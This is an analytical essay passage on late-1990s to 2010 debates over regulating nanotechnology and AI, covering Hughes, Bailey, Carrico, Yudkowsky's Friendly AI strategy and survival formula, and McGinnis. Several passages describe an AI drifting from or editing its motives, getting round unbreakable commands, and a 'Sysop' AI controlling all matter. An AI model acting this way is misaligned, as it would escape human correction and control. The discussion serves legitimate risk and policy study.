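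If the third axis is independent of the other two, people can be enthusiastic about technology and hold any view about taxes. Hughes wanted to combine that enthusiasm with social democracy. He pointed out that the left had mostly championed science until the Second World War. Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb and the environmental movement then made many leftists suspicious of it. Libertarians took over the defence of technology, and equality got little attention. Hughes thought the left was wrong to attack technologies instead of the power relations around them. He argued that if the left condemned biotechnology just for being a product of capitalism, it would have to reject every other technology too. He also thought left-wing Luddism was "boring and depressing" and would never inspire a mass movement.

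Hughes's evidence for the new axis was that people who agreed on little else were campaigning together. For example, the activist Jeremy Rifkin collected more than a hundred signatures from bioethicists and progressives for a petition that implicitly backed a Republican bill against embryo research. But by Hughes's own account, many signatories did not realise that the bill would make medical research a crime, so the petition is poor evidence of a lasting alliance. The general idea has survived, and Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, again considers whether a new polarity is developing in politics.

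Joy does not fit neatly on this axis. He approved of golden rice, and he wanted limits on GNR technologies because they might kill everyone, whereas others wanted limits because they thought the technologies unnatural. A person could consistently welcome genetic enhancement and want to forbid self-replicating machines, so the axis is more useful for understanding the dispute over designer babies than the one over relinquishment.

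### Why Hughes thought libertarians needed the state

Hughes's most important argument to libertarian transhumanists was that only governments can protect people from a technological catastrophe. More's remedy for harm to outsiders was restitution, which insurance could cover after a large accident. Joy himself had suggested compulsory insurance. Hughes objected that no insurance policy covers accidental destruction of the biosphere.

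He gave no figures, but a made-up example can test the argument. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-million risk each year of killing all six billion people. If each life counts as $1 million, the harm would be $6 quadrillion and the expected cost to the world would be $6 billion a year. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year. Counting the lives of its owners and staff, whose fear of dying a libertarian might expect to make them careful, adds only another $10,000 if there are 10,000 of them. The company would have a selfish reason to spend up to about $20,000 a year to remove a risk that costs the world $6 billion.

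Insurance could not cover human extinction. An insurer would need more than 150 years of world output at the 2002 rate to pay the claim, and no one would be alive to receive the money. Insurers also base premiums largely on past losses, and they have no past human extinctions to use. Joy's insurance suggestion could still make developers more careful about smaller accidents.

Hughes was right that liability and insurance cannot deal with extinction, but that doesn't show that governments can. A government could tax the company in advance or forbid its most dangerous designs, but it would have to guess at the same unknown probability as the insurer. It would also have a milder version of the company's problem, because a country with 5 percent of the world's people would bear only $300 million of the $6 billion yearly cost and might leave the rest to other countries. The argument therefore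 supports international regulation more than national regulation, as Hughes later concluded.

Hughes also wanted regulation to protect the technologies from frightened voters. He thought that if the only choices were an unregulated market and a ban, the public would demand the ban. He wanted agencies to be independent of both corporations and "vocal extremists", and to require proof that an enhancement was safe without holding it back because of vague anxieties. His example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. He thought frauds and botched procedures in cryonics could turn the public against transhumanist technology in general.

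Safety rules would not reassure people who feared that the rich would buy healthier, cleverer and longer-lived children. Hughes wanted national health insurance to pay for genetic choice and enhancement. He also expected AI and nanotechnology to destroy many jobs, and warned that the unemployed might smash machines again unless governments provided retraining, shorter working hours and a guaranteed income. In his FAQ, Bostrom linked inequality to catastrophe more directly, warning that a superintelligence built to serve only its programmers or a corporation could permanently deprive most of humanity of its future. He counted this as an existential risk, meaning an event that would end intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential.

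Hughes developed these ideas in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). A hostile review, Betterhumans' *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005), ridiculed his hope that a future world government would pay for everyone to redesign themselves and their children, when millions of children were dying of malnutrition and measles. Those deaths are a good reason to doubt that universal enhancement would come soon, but a weaker objection to the principle, because vaccines and penicillin were once new and have since reached millions of people in very poor countries.

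Hughes also warned that monopolies and overly generous patents could slow research and restrict access to its results. Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism*, a favourable review of the book, mentions special patent rules that would let scientists in poor countries reuse patented medicines for local needs. Libertarians could accept this argument fairly easily because a patent is a monopoly granted by the state, but for the same reason the argument does little to justify a larger state.

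Hughes told libertarians that if they became posthuman, they would need a liberal state that protected minorities, and allies in the civil rights movements. People who had radically changed themselves would frighten their neighbours and be "severely outnumbered", so weapons and superior reflexes would not save them. The Betterhumans reviewer objected to Hughes's theory of rights. According to the review, he based rights on self-awareness and classed embryos, fetuses and people with profound cognitive disabilities as kinds of property. That is a serious objection to his ethics, but his political argument doesn't depend on this theory, because a state could give rights to posthumans without taking them from any human being.

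Finally, Hughes accused libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency for admiring the market as a natural order that nobody had designed while wanting to replace natural bodies with designed ones. He overlooked Hayek's stronger argument, which is about what planners can know. Hayek's followers can accept that argument without believing that whatever is natural is good. Hughes was more persuasive when he added that markets are not natural, because they depend on laws, courts and police.

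### What if the majority votes for a ban?

The libertarian science writer Ronald Bailey reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*. He agreed that biopolitics would cut across left and right, but accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Bailey argued that the Enlightenment had produced liberal democracy partly by keeping questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. Citizens do not vote on whom their neighbours sleep with or what their neighbours read, and he thought they should not vote on technologies of birth and death either.

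Bailey feared that a majority might well vote to ban those technologies, and pointed out that the social democracies Hughes admired were already doing so. Germany, Austria and Norway forbade creating human embryonic stem cell lines, while private research remained legal in the United States. This weakens Hughes's claim that good regulation prevents bans. Someone who believes that embryos have a right to life will not change their mind because an agency says the research is safe. Hughes more or less accepted this in a 2009 interview with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank he directed. He thought policy could address worries about safety and equality, but not the belief that God had created people to have a certain kind of body.

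Britain is better evidence for Hughes than for Bailey. Bailey also listed it among the countries that outlawed cloning for medical research, but its fertility regulator had licensed scientists in Newcastle in August 2004 to clone human embryos for stem cell research. A strong public agency thus permitted work that many other countries prohibited.

Bailey's appeal to privacy, like the Extropians' appeal to self-experiment, is strong against rules on personal enhancement but weak against rules on self-replicating weapons, which endanger people who never consented. Hughes defended both kinds of rule at once, which made it easier for critics to confuse them. The danger Bailey saw was still real, because a government with enough power to stop a plague could also use that power to ban a longevity drug.

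The rhetorician Dale Carrico defended the democratic approach in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005). He argued that technology can be emancipating if "legitimate democratic processes and accountable authorities" regulate it and the people affected share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. This suggests a partial answer to Bailey, since a ban that mainly harmed sick people could be unfair even if a majority had voted for it. But voters would still disagree about what was fair, and Carrico's definition does not specify who would make the final decision.

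Carrico called this outlook technoprogressivism. Hughes told the IEET interviewer that "technoprogressive" was a "much more elegant term" than democratic transhumanism, and that people in the movement had adopted it since his book. The new name also covered people who favoured public investment in technology and strong regulation but didn't want to become posthuman.

Carrico, by contrast, turned against transhumanism. In *Guarding Against Technoprogressive Avant-Gardism* (2005) he had already put a shared commitment to democracy and fairness ahead of shared enthusiasm for particular technologies. P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* quotes his later view that transhumanism had a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on public debate. He thought the movement exploited the panic and greed that new technology already provokes, and turned complicated developments into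 simple dramas.

In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) distinguished actual technologies, which have different uses and affect different people, from "technology" in general, which he called a myth that hides those differences. If Carrico is right, it makes little sense to be for or against technology as such, and Hughes's third axis is misleading. Hughes could reply that the axis describes how people take sides, not how they should, but regulators still have to judge each technology separately.

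### Hughes's answer to Joy

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) replied directly to Joy's *Wired* essay. He called it a "Luddite jeremiad" but agreed that engineered plagues, runaway nanomachines and self-willed AI could be catastrophic, and that even a small chance of this deserved a serious response. He rejected relinquishment because governments had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that also had valuable peaceful uses. Like More, he added that researchers need to work with dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines against them.

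Hughes also argued that giving up technology has its own extinction risks. New technologies might protect people from epidemics, asteroids and rapid climate change, so over several decades renunciation could be more dangerous than progress. This is a good reason to count risks on both sides. But humans have survived natural hazards for roughly 200,000 years, so such hazards are probably far less likely to wipe them out in any particular century than the dangers Joy described.

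Hughes proposed international regulation, with powers of inspection and enforcement, instead of relinquishment. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the safety of nuclear power and looks for secret weapons programmes. Joy had also wanted inspectors, but to enforce limits on research, whereas Hughes would let most research continue and have inspectors look for misuse. Countries and companies would probably find that easier to accept, but it might be harder to enforce because permitted and forbidden work could look much the same.

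Hughes knew that ordinary inspections would not be enough, since people could do dangerous biological research in very small laboratories, so he wanted automated monitoring. Satellites would detect the heat of runaway nanomachines, an idea he took from Freitas, and the networks that fight computer viruses would detect self-willed software. National and international authorities would review some research before publication. A special tax on companies that profited from risky technologies would fund research into safer designs and defences. Countries that broke the rules would face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. *Citizen Cyborg*, as Bailey quoted it, had already proposed that the United Nations should have a "permanent standing international army" and the power to tax corporations and nations.

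The proposals were most specific in biology. Hughes endorsed a plan by the Harvard biologist George Church for machines that synthesise DNA. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous pathogens, register it with an international authority and sell it only to approved laboratories. A legislature could fairly easily make this law. Hughes was much vaguer on some of the hardest questions, such as which scientific papers the authorities should censor and how anyone would recognise self-willed software, even though he had criticised Joy's proposal as impractical.

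Reviewing papers before publication also fits awkwardly with his earlier wish to protect the "public commons" of biomedical information. Hughes noted that Kurzweil and Joy agreed on the need for some restrictions. In a joint 2005 *New York Times* article, they condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Joy had wanted limits on knowledge from the start, and Kurzweil, one of his best-known critics, now accepted them for a specific danger.

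Bioshield gave Hughes better evidence for public spending than his remark about insurance did. The US government launched this multibillion-dollar programme in 2004 to encourage drug companies to develop vaccines and treatments for biological weapons. The companies stayed away because they expected to sell almost only to governments and to make too little profit. If firms would not make these defences even with subsidies on offer, an unregulated market was unlikely to supply them. Hughes answered the libertarian fear that regulation would stifle research by pointing out that most 20th-century innovation had come from large university, corporate and military laboratories that worked under regulation. This shows that research and regulation can coexist, though not that regulation makes research faster.

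The plan's greatest weakness was that governments might never agree to it. Hughes admitted that the powerful international agencies he proposed might sound as "quixotic" as a voluntary ban. The history he told was mostly discouraging. The Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 convention, and neither it nor the United States would let international inspectors move freely through its laboratories. Hughes also wrote that the United States withdrew from the convention in 2001. It actually remained a member but rejected a proposed inspection system, which still supports his point that verification is hard.

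Even so, imperfect regulation may do less harm than an imperfect ban, because law-abiding scientists can still develop vaccines and detectors if some laboratories evade the rules. This gives Hughes a good answer to More's fear of disarming responsible people, as long as the permitted research does not help attackers just as much.

### Should governments license superintelligence?

AI was the hardest technology to fit into this plan. In his reply to Joy, Hughes called the idea of a research "facility" irrelevant to AI, because dangerous software could appear anywhere on the world's networks. He was only partly right. Companies in the 2020s train their most capable AI systems in huge data centres, which inspectors could find much more easily than a small biology laboratory, although copies of the finished software are harder to trace.

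Hughes (2007) discussed AI at greater length in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He thought machine minds more intelligent than humans were very likely within 50 years and probably very dangerous. He was especially worried about programs that nobody had deliberately designed to be intelligent. His example was the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over as many as two million computers. When researchers tried to study it, the infected machines flooded them with internet traffic. Hughes wanted governments and security companies to extend their defences against such software to detect and stop self-willed AI.

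Hughes also cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 as an existing legal model. Under it, about 40 countries restricted exports of weapons and of some software and supercomputers. He suggested that people should need a licence to use dangerous AI, as they do to drive a car. He added that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level, as with nuclear weapons, and that perhaps some kinds of AI should be illegal. But he offered these ideas for discussion and did not specify the level, the tests for a licence or the agency that would issue it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard also argued for regulating AI.

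Hughes welcomed the Singularity Institute's work on Friendly AI but did not want to rely on it. He argued that an AI's motives might drift, or that the AI might edit them, and that it was "magical thinking" to expect a few programmers in a laboratory to solve the world's problems. He preferred to keep human brains in control and to enhance human intelligence so that people could keep up. He said that *Citizen Cyborg* had made the related point that superintelligent humans would need to be friendly too.

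This strategy works only if the authorities notice a dangerous AI and respond before it becomes too powerful to stop. Hughes conceded that they would probably need AI of their own, which they might not be able to control. He also knew that many in his audience expected an AI to improve itself far too quickly for enhanced humans to keep up. If they were right, he replied, people would have to discuss how to prevent it. Detecting such an AI once it existed would be too late, so regulators would have to stop certain systems from being built. On AI, Hughes was therefore willing to consider something close to the relinquishment Joy had asked for.

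## Why did Yudkowsky argue for building a safe AI before nanotechnology arrived?

In February 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians' email list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that no ordinary defence could stop. He thought AI was the one technology that might help people control the others, so he wanted careful programmers to build a Friendly AI quickly, before nanotechnology arrived.

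Yudkowsky (2001) turned this view into a policy in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute launched on 15 June 2001. The sixth chapter compares regulation, relinquishment and support for chosen technologies. Yudkowsky had reached his main premise about nanotechnology almost four years earlier, at 17, in a long argument about whether anyone could defend a city against attacking nanomachines.

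### Could anyone defend against nanomachines?

The argument happened on the Extropians' list in August and September 1997. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, had imagined a badly programmed dishwashing machine that escaped and spread like a bacterial infection, while survivors in sealed bunkers designed a predator to destroy it. Bostrom answered that someone might deliberately build a machine to eliminate all life, which would be much worse. Yudkowsky agreed and thought the bunkers would fail because the machines would probably get inside before anyone noticed them.

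Yudkowsky called deliberate weapons of this kind "black goo", as opposed to the "gray goo" an accident might produce. He thought people worried too much about accidents, since manufacturers could avoid using machines that copy themselves, for example by broadcasting the plans to the machines, as in Merkle's design. Drexler's later argument that manufacturing needs no replicators would not have reassured him much, because he feared people who wanted a weapon.

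Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he thought destroying things is easier than creating them. He pointed out that people still catch colds even though the human immune system is far more sophisticated than any virus and learns from experience. A virus as sophisticated as the immune system, he argued, would win easily. Sandberg asked for hard calculations and warned that people overestimate the risk of huge disasters and turn to authoritarian solutions out of fear. Yudkowsky had no calculations to offer, but argued that machines able to build cities could also destroy them and could presumably make nuclear weapons. Freitas later described *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as a first effort at quantitative analysis, but it covered replicators that consume living matter rather than machines that build bombs.

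Sandberg and Yudkowsky then tried to work out how a siege would go. Sandberg gave his city diamond walls, sealed compartments and artificial antibodies. In Yudkowsky's version, the attackers surround the city and set off explosions that each destroy one layer of the wall and one layer of their own machines, until the city is the size of an apple core. Both sides lose the same amount in each explosion, but the attackers can turn everything around them into more machines, while the city has limited material. Sandberg replied that the defenders don't need to destroy the attackers, because binding them into an inert mass is easier than building something that eats them. Yudkowsky accepted that this would favour the defence, though he still worried about explosives.

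He based part of his picture of the battle on Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which one stray particle can wreck a large structure, but he admitted that molecules are far more robust. Neither man knew enough about machines that didn't exist to settle the matter. Yudkowsky had good reason to say that a defence might fail, but not to treat failure as nearly certain.

Sandberg later complained that Yudkowsky kept changing the weapon. He compared this to requiring an elevator's security systems to work when somebody blows up the building. He wanted planners to match each threat with its own countermeasure. This is sensible, but attackers will look for a weapon that has no countermeasure. No city can withstand a nuclear attack, for example, so countries already rely on the threat of retaliation instead.

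Yudkowsky therefore needed to show that retaliation would not deter a nanotechnological attack, and his case for this was better. He argued in January 1999 that countries could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons, that a surprise attack would be more likely to succeed, and that the winner would gain more. He had also argued that far more people would have it. When Mark Grant, another list member, joked that people in 1337 might have expected the first country with gunpowder to rule the world, Yudkowsky replied that gunpowder could not subdue an enemy within days, but nanotechnology could. Nuclear weapons could have done that too, but nanotechnology reproduces, so everyone could have it. He thought three or four nanotechnological powers might deter one another, but that humanity would be "doomed" if there were more than a hundred.

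Carl Feynman, who worked in software, gave the best reasons for doubting all this. He estimated that the simplest self-reproducing machine would need about a million bits of design information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. IBM's OS/360, the first longer program he knew of, took 5,000 person-years to write. He expected nanotechnology to arrive in several stages, each needing thousands of person-years of work by good scientists and engineers. Whoever led at one stage would have to sell products or threaten people to pay for the next, so rivals would notice and catch up. Feynman also doubted that conquest would be profitable. Nanotechnology would make it cheaper to defeat a country, but would also make the country's goods and labour hardly worth taking.

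Feynman's argument about profit does not cover attackers who want to kill people for its own sake, but his argument about engineering does, because a lone fanatic could not do thousands of years of work in secret. He made one large exception, agreeing with Bostrom that nanotechnology could mature almost instantly if superintelligence came first. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's plan, because an AI that arrived first might bring nanotechnology with it, leaving people no time to correct the AI if it turned out to be unfriendly.

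Bostrom mostly took Yudkowsky's side. He thought only an infallible global immune system would be enough, and suspected that ideological prejudice lay behind the belief that an effective defence must exist. In September 1997 he proposed four points of near consensus. Feynman "utterly" rejected one of them, the claim that a leading nanotechnological power with no ethical motives would gain by eliminating its rivals.

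Yudkowsky first proposed political remedies. In 1997 he thought a single small group would have to control nanotechnology, and he proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before anyone released it. By January 1999 he had settled on AI. In *Major Technologies*, he named a self-improving "seed AI" as humanity's best hope and said gray goo or a nuclear war over nanotechnology was most likely to destroy humanity. He expected one outcome or the other by about 2025.

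In 2002, Hughes accused the Extropians of dismissing such dangers. Yudkowsky objected that he himself could claim "the most worried outlook" in the 1997 debate. The emails support his claim, although Bostrom was almost as worried.

### Two risks or one

In January 2001 Yudkowsky explained why he wanted a Friendly AI before nanotechnology to John Marlow, a list member who favoured nanotechnology but opposed building an AI more intelligent than people. Marlow did not think it very bright to create something smarter than humans and hand it all the weapons. Yudkowsky answered that handing them to a human would be worse. He argued that if nanotechnology came first, people would face two risks, because they would have to survive it and then face superhuman intelligence anyway, and a shield against nanomachines could not build a Friendly AI. If a Friendly AI came first, it could help with nanotechnology,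 which would leave only the risk of building the AI.

This argument can work even if AI is the more dangerous technology. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance, and a Friendly AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity then has a 50 percent chance of surviving if AI comes first, and a 45 percent chance (0.9 × 0.5) if nanotechnology does. But the calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If programmers used the extra years to reduce its risk to 40 percent, humanity's chance with nanotechnology first would rise to 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6), making that the better order. Yudkowsky expected the delay to make AI more dangerous instead, because nanotechnology would provide computers so powerful that anyone who owned one could produce an AI by brute force.

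Supporters of shields also relied on AI. Michael Butler, another list member, quoted a passage in which Drexler expected AI systems to multiply the traditional advantages of the defence. Bostrom's imaginary dialogue, set in 2050, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*, it ends with the claim that defences against nanotechnological attack need greater-than-human intelligence and that slowing down would only increase the danger. Bostrom later developed the question of which technologies should arrive first into a general rule.

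This plan would work only if people could trust the AI. Yudkowsky summarised Friendliness for human readers as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He wanted programmers to build an AI that wanted to be Friendly and would therefore want to stay so, rather than restrain a hostile one with unbreakable commands, which a self-improving AI could eventually get round. His example was Gandhi, who could have decided to become evil but had no wish to, because evil would have hurt the people he cared about. The AI would treat what its programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence that might be mistaken, so it could correct their errors as it learned more.

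In Yudkowsky's most ambitious scenario, an AI he called the Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and make dangerous uses of nanotechnology impossible. The Sysop would solve the problem he had raised in 1997, when he wanted one small group to control nanotechnology and asked who would guard the guardians. He told Marlow that power would not make an AI less trustworthy, since power corrupts humans only because their ancestors evolved to win power struggles. He was right that an AI need not inherit human ambition, but it might still find power useful for almost any goal, and a more powerful AI would do more damage if its programmers had made a mistake.

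### The survival formula

In the same email to Marlow, written on 13 January 2001, Yudkowsky gave a formula for humanity's chances:

probability of survival = *a* × *f* × *s*

Here *a* is the probability that AI comes before nanotechnology, *f* that Friendly AI is possible, and *s* that the first group to create AI makes it Friendly. Yudkowsky multiplied the probabilities because humanity needed all three conditions to hold. He could see no outcome except a short war if nanotechnology came first, and he thought humanity was "screwed, period" if Friendly AI was impossible.

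Yudkowsky did not put numbers into the formula, but invented ones can show when a delay would improve the chance of survival. If *a* is 0.6, *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, the probability of survival is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. Suppose AI developers slow down to work on safety, which makes AI less likely to come first but more likely to be Friendly. If *a* falls to 0.45 and *s* rises to 0.7, the probability becomes 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.252, and the delay is just worthwhile. If *s* rises only to 0.65, the probability is 0.234 and the delay is a mistake. *f* does not affect this choice, because a delay does not change whether Friendly AI is possible.

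The formula also assumes that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first, which is much too pessimistic if Feynman was right. If humanity instead has a 20 percent chance of surviving both nanotechnology and the AI that follows it, the first plan gives a chance of survival of 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the slower one gives 0.252 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.362. The advantage of waiting grows from about 1 percentage point to about 4. Yudkowsky's hurry therefore depended heavily on his view of nanotechnological war.

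Joy, moreover, wanted to hold back both nanotechnology and AI. If governments slowed both equally, *a* might stay at 0.6 while *s* rose to 0.7, and the chance of survival would rise from 0.24 to 0.336. Yudkowsky would answer that governments could not do this, and that computers would keep improving in the meantime, which would lower *s*.

### Was Yudkowsky fair to Joy?

Yudkowsky thought Joy had made a simple mistake about risk. In an email on 30 April 2001 to Eugene Leitl, who wanted AI researchers to wait, Yudkowsky compared two choices. The first has a 1 percent chance of no extinction risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk. The second has a certain 20 percent risk. The first is almost three times as dangerous, with a total risk of 59.4 percent (0.99 × 60 percent). Yudkowsky argued that Joy would still prefer it, because Joy treated a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as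 "identical total disasters" and cared only about the chance of having no risk at all.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains a more extreme version, in which Yudkowsky described two choices. The first carries a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk and an "alleged" 5 percent chance of avoiding all risk, for a total risk of 85.5 percent. The second carries a 20 percent risk that is certain to be faced. Frightened people might still choose the first, and he compared them to someone who runs from one danger straight into a larger one.

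The arithmetic is correct, but the figures are illustrations, not estimates, and Joy would dispute most of the assumptions behind them. In the email, a failed attempt at relinquishment triples the risk from 20 to 60 percent. If that were true, relinquishment would need at least a two-in-three chance of success to be worth trying. If a failed attempt left the risk at 20 percent, even a 1 percent chance of success would lower the overall risk. Yudkowsky and Max More both thought a failed ban would make disaster more likely, but neither could measure by how much.

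Yudkowsky's account of Joy's motives was unfair. Joy did compare dangers. He rejected Drexler's shield because he expected it to be as dangerous as the machines it was meant to stop, and he never accepted that building an AI first carried only a 20 percent risk. The criticism is fairer as a comment on what Joy left out, since he did not estimate how likely relinquishment was to fail or explain what would happen if most countries obeyed and a few did not. Anyone who proposes a ban needs to answer that question, just as advocates of building a superintelligence need to say what happens if it isn't Friendly.

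### Why waiting looked dangerous

More had argued that a ban would disarm responsible people. Yudkowsky added that AI would become easier to build every year, even if nobody worked on it, because computers were improving. In March 2001 a single chip could do about a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. The number of computers connected to the internet was also growing.

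Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human ability that slowly descends as computing power grows. Peaks beneath the line represent the best AI projects, and the first AI appears when the line touches the highest peak. Its builders would be among the most capable researchers in the world, and he hoped they would also be able to make their AI Friendly. As the line falls further, less capable people can build AI too. With vast computing power, any good hacker could do it, and with a network a million times as powerful as a human brain, somebody might do it by accident.

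In an exchange that Yudkowsky later quoted, Marlow asked whether AI depended on quality rather than quantity. Yudkowsky allowed for both, because more computing power can make up for less understanding. But he thought Friendliness depended on good design and a deep understanding of the problem, which computing power could not replace. More powerful computers would therefore make AI easier to build without making Friendly AI easier. They might also let an AI improve itself faster once it was able to, leaving less time to fix mistakes. He concluded that a Friendly AI should appear soon after computers first became powerful enough for AI of any kind.

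This is a serious argument against stopping AI research while computers keep improving, but a weaker one against pausing only the building of AI while theorists keep studying Friendliness. Yudkowsky wrote that the understanding needed for a workable theory stayed constant as computers improved, but people can gain that understanding over time. If the theory needed 20 years of work and AI was 10 years away, a delay could help even though each year made AI easier to build.

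His argument also assumed that skill at building AI and concern for safety would usually go together. He hoped they would, but he listed the ability to accept that Friendliness is necessary as a separate factor. His own career shows that the two can be separate, since by MIRI's later account he co-founded an institute to accelerate AI before he realised that giving it human values would be a problem.

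### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky believed that relinquishing AI was practically impossible and that trying would be harmful. The headings of the policy chapter mark regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He distinguished AI and nanotechnology from technologies such as cloning. A public backlash might keep cloning rare, secretive and expensive, and opponents of cloning could count that as a victory even if a few people cloned themselves abroad. But a ban on superintelligence or self-replicating weapons would have to prevent anyone from ever building the first one.

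Joy had written that "we" should relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed, and that if humanity could agree on this, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing and put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing only after seeing one from nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

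Yudkowsky argued that if governments outlawed AI research, the most advanced project would probably belong to a rogue state or fringe group that cared less about Friendliness. Legitimate researchers would stop sharing ideas about safety, and the public could no longer see what AI projects were doing. Even a failed campaign for a ban could do harm if it persuaded people that AI was evil and made it harder to discuss how to build it well.

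A ban could drive research underground, but secret groups would have less money, fewer good scientists and less access to other people's results. Yudkowsky's own theory implies that they would need more powerful computers to make up for this, and so would take longer. He admitted that a ban could make sense if the extra years were worth letting a disobedient state or group develop the technology first. He did not try to work out how many extra years would be enough, perhaps because he thought the delay would be short.

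Yudkowsky's objections to regulation were more practical. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded reassuring, such as the kind of unbreakable commands Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, and to treat an AI's ability to correct its goals as a loophole. A review board would help only if it understood the problem better than at least one of the leading projects, and it might force worse ideas on all the others. Inspectors could easily check whether nanotechnologists had encrypted a replicator's blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's rule required, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves about their motives. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code, because programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised.

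Yudkowsky was right that a law can't guarantee a Friendly AI, but it could still forbid some obviously reckless projects. His objection about verification also applies to his own plan. If outsiders can't tell whether a project has made its AI Friendly, the programmers may not be able to tell either, and they have stronger motives to believe they have succeeded. He did want other people to judge AI projects, using test problems and lists of design features, but he thought informal pressure would work better than formal requirements. Hughes later preferred licences and international monitoring, which could restrain developers who ignored informal pressure.

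Yudkowsky used "selective support" to mean choosing a good technology and trying to make it arrive sooner. The Singularity Institute did this by starting its own Friendly AI project, spreading its theory and encouraging other projects to adopt it. He liked this strategy because it did not require political power. A ban achieves little until enough governments agree to it, whereas each new programmer or donor can help a project immediately.

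This is an advantage for a small organisation, but support can have side effects. An institute that tells the world how powerful AI will be may attract people who want that power and ignore the advice about safety. In the survival formula, this would increase *a* and reduce *s*.

### Would Friendliness be cheap?

Selective support works best if safety does not slow a project down much. Yudkowsky expected even a rushed project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. Rivals that ignored Friendliness would then save less than a tenth of the work, and differences in funding or talent would probably matter more. A good theory of Friendliness could spread easily because adopting it would add little work.

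Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with much more computing power than AI required. Programmers could then produce AI by directed evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best and repeats the process. He thought it would be harder to make such an AI Friendly, and that this work would take up most of the programmers' time, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He guessed that humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. If, for example, each project independently had a 5 percent chance of skipping the Friendliness work, the chance that none of them did would be 60 percent with ten projects and about 0.6 percent with a hundred.

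Yudkowsky's estimate that Friendliness would take little effort was a prediction from his own theory, not a result from any working AI. It also counted the work of writing the code but not the research needed beforehand. The code might take only a few months once programmers knew what to write, but finding that out might take decades, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding. A careless project could skip all of that research. Testing could also add a lot of work, especially if the programmers had to stop and start again when an AI behaved badly.

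Yudkowsky also assumed that programmers would choose an AI's motives directly. He told Marlow that an AI would feel no obligation to its creators unless someone put it there. Developers of the leading AI systems of the 2020s train a large network on enormous amounts of data, using an automatic process that adjusts its connections until it performs well, rather than writing its motives line by line. This is not directed evolution, but it also uses computing power to find a program that nobody designed in detail. If modern training is closer to directed evolution than to direct programming, Yudkowsky's exception fits modern AI better than his main prediction does, and competition between developers is more dangerous than he expected.

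### McGinnis's case for government support

Nine years later John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, used Yudkowsky's work to argue for a different public policy. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) agreed that relinquishment was hopeless but thought the US government should pay for research on friendly AI.

McGinnis began his argument against prohibition by noting that somebody would have to turn relinquishment into specific laws. The United States was unlikely to adopt such laws alone because AI had become important to its armed forces, which had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. If it did give up AI, hostile countries would have more reason to develop it. A treaty would need inspectors, who already struggled to detect nuclear weapons programmes. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities and relatively few technologies, whereas McGinnis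 thought there were many routes to AI and that people could do the research "in a garage".

McGinnis was also sceptical of Joy's proposal that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath. Many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, governments would not let military researchers keep the oath, and companies would pay others to break it. Even honest scientists could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to a dangerous AI. These are good objections to relying on an oath, but McGinnis was wrong to call it Joy's main idea for carrying out relinquishment, since Joy had also asked for an inspection regime on an unprecedented scale. The claim about garages is also weaker now that the most capable AI systems need huge data centres.

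McGinnis shared Yudkowsky's doubt that officials could write good rules for friendly AI. He thought the government did not know enough to define the goal clearly, which also made it hard to offer a prize. He proposed instead research grants like those of the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small, and the government would expand it if it worked.

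McGinnis wanted public money to give friendly AI enough momentum to beat less friendly versions, and he noted that this differed from the Singularity Institute's apparent preference for a hands-off government. He also expected AI to help governments analyse the dangers and benefits of other new technologies, which he thought gave the public a reason besides safety to pay for it. Yudkowsky distrusted panels of distinguished scientists, and a grant panel could back the wrong theory. But it would do less harm than a regulator with the same mistaken ideas, because researchers it turned down could look for money elsewhere.

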